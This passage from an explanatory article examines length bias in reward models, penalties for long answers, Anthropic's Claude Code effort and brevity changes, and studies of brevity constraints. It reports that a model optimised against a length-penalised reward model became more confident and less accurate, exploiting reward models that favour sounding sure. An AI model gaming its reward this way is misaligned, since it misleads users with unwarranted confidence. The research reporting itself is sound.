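| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction closed about three-quarters of the gap between concise and padded solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B's initial gap was only 7.5 points, and its change in accuracy on padded solutions could have been due to chance. Fein and colleagues note that some reward models may encode a bias along several directions, in which case removing one leaves the others. Without its length bias, DeBERTa was close to guessing on padded solutions too.

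On a broader benchmark, the correction slightly lowered the five reward models' average accuracy, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The researchers also had a model write 64 solutions to each mathematics problem and used the reward models to pick the best. The correction raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, a small improvement on ordinary output compared with the large one on deliberately padded answers.

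The correction also won't necessarily make chatbots more concise. The newer reward models had been penalising length too heavily, so correcting them raises the scores they give long answers.

### When less length means more confidence

Penalizing length can cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model to earn high scores from one of the Skywork reward models, and subtracted either four or eight points for every 100 tokens. The model's answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When the researchers trained the model without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

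These penalties were heavy. The useful answer about rice is 100 words (about 130 tokens) longer than the short one. At four points per 100 tokens, it would have to earn 5.2 more points than the short answer before training favoured it. A lighter penalty might do less harm.

Confidence may have risen because reward models also score it higher. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models were on average about 23 percentage points less likely to score a correct answer above a wrong one if the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty. When length no longer raises the score, sounding sure is one of the remaining ways to do so. Admitting uncertainty also takes extra words, so a length penalty further discourages it.

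Developers could easily miss this, because they often check a correction by having the reward model score a fixed set of answers, while the chat model's answers change as it trains on the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, one that shifts the bias elsewhere and one that goes too far can all produce identical results on a fixed set. They examined 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had succeeded, though some may have. They recommend testing each correction on the answers models write after optimisation, using at least two starting models, and reporting changes in confidence and flattery as well as length.

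### Instructions and settings

Developers and users can also ask for shorter answers. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* reports that suitable prompts cut the energy used for answers by 25 to 60 per cent while preserving their quality. Dubois and colleagues' concise instruction is a reasonable model because it asks for brevity without sacrificing necessary information. But their judge strongly preferred GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, so a developer who relied on an unadjusted judge would have concluded that the instruction made the model worse.

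Some models also have settings for the length of the answer or the amount of reasoning. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the "effort" setting controls how much the model thinks. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default from high to medium on 4 March 2026. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable.

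Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to remind people they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and later set an even higher default for Opus 4.7. People evidently noticed the loss of quality more readily than they changed the setting, so the default largely determines how much reasoning they get.

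Long lists of rules may not be a good way to make newer models concise. In July 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80 per cent. He also passed on advice that lists of things not to do can make the latest models' results worse. A developer who bans 20 stock phrases might therefore get less padding but worse answers.

### Four days of short messages in Claude Code

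A brevity instruction had already caused problems for Anthropic. Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic says this made the model better at hard problems but also used more tokens. To limit the extra output, the company adjusted the model's training, changed how Claude Code displayed its thinking, and added an instruction to the system prompt. The instruction limited text between tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a test) to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

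The instruction took effect on 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code, and in that investigation it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April and now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the prompt.

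The evidence against the instruction is fairly weak. Anthropic mentions a drop in only one evaluation and doesn't give the margin of error. It also says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Many of users' complaints can't have been about brevity, because they began in March, when the effort setting was too low and a bug was deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

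Still, that bug suggests how a word limit might cause harm. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit stay available to it. When the bug deleted all but the latest reasoning, the model became forgetful and repeated itself. Notes written between tool calls also stay in the conversation, and a model limited to 25 words may leave out something it needs 20 steps later. Anthropic doesn't say whether such omissions caused the drop in quality.

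### When brevity helps accuracy

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports an apparently opposite result. He tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense, and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then gave these 115 problems to three small and four larger models, with and without an instruction to be brief. The instruction allowed up to 50 words for mathematics and ten for reading comprehension.

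Without a brevity constraint, the larger models answered 40.2 per cent of the problems correctly. With one, they answered 66.5 per cent correctly, while the small models fell from 84.4 to 81.3 per cent. The larger models' median output fell from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that their extra words had led them into errors. This is plausible, because if each unnecessary step has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a mistake, a model that adds 20 such steps has a 67 per cent chance of introducing none.

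But 26 points is probably an overestimate, because Hakim chose these problems because the larger models did poorly on them. If a model gets some questions wrong partly by bad luck, almost any rewording of the prompt will lead it to get some of them right. Repeating the original prompt wouldn't reveal this, because he set the models to give the same answer each time. A new prompt that didn't mention length would have been a better comparison. Another problem is that a program picked out the final answers and may have misread some of the longer responses, which might help explain why the larger models trailed by 71 points on the selected problems from a set of easy science questions.

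Even if the whole gain is real, it may matter little overall. The 115 problems are 7.7 per cent of the total, so a gain of 26.3 points on them would raise the score on all 1,485 problems by

$$0.077 \times 26.3 \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

if nothing else changed. A loss of just 2.2 points on the remaining problems would cancel it out, and Hakim didn't test the instruction on them.

So brevity could help on Hakim's selected problems and still lower a model's average score. It also didn't help in all of his own tests. On reading questions that required combining several sentences, the larger models fell slightly further behind the small ones. A 50-word limit leaves room for two or three lines of arithmetic, but when he asked for the answer alone, with no room for reasoning, accuracy declined for both groups. He takes this as a sign that some reasoning is useful.

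The tasks were also very different. Hakim's models answered one self-contained question at a time, so the text was no longer needed once they had the answer. A coding agent may take dozens of steps, and what it writes at one step can guide the next.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) supports a distinction between text that contains working and text that only fills space. It compares image-reading models that answer concisely, models that are wordy in a general way, and models that write out their reasoning. The generally wordy models were no more accurate than the concise ones. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy in some areas, but less often in models with 4 billion parameters than in those with 2 billion. The models differed in their training as well as their wordiness, so the comparison isn't a clean test. It still fits both of the other results, since cutting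 filler shouldn't reduce accuracy, but cutting the working can cause mistakes.

If that is right, a limit on the final message alone should be fairly safe, because the model writes it after the work is done. Neither Anthropic nor Hakim tested such a limit on its own. Anthropic's instruction also limited the notes, and Hakim's models had to do their working within the answer.
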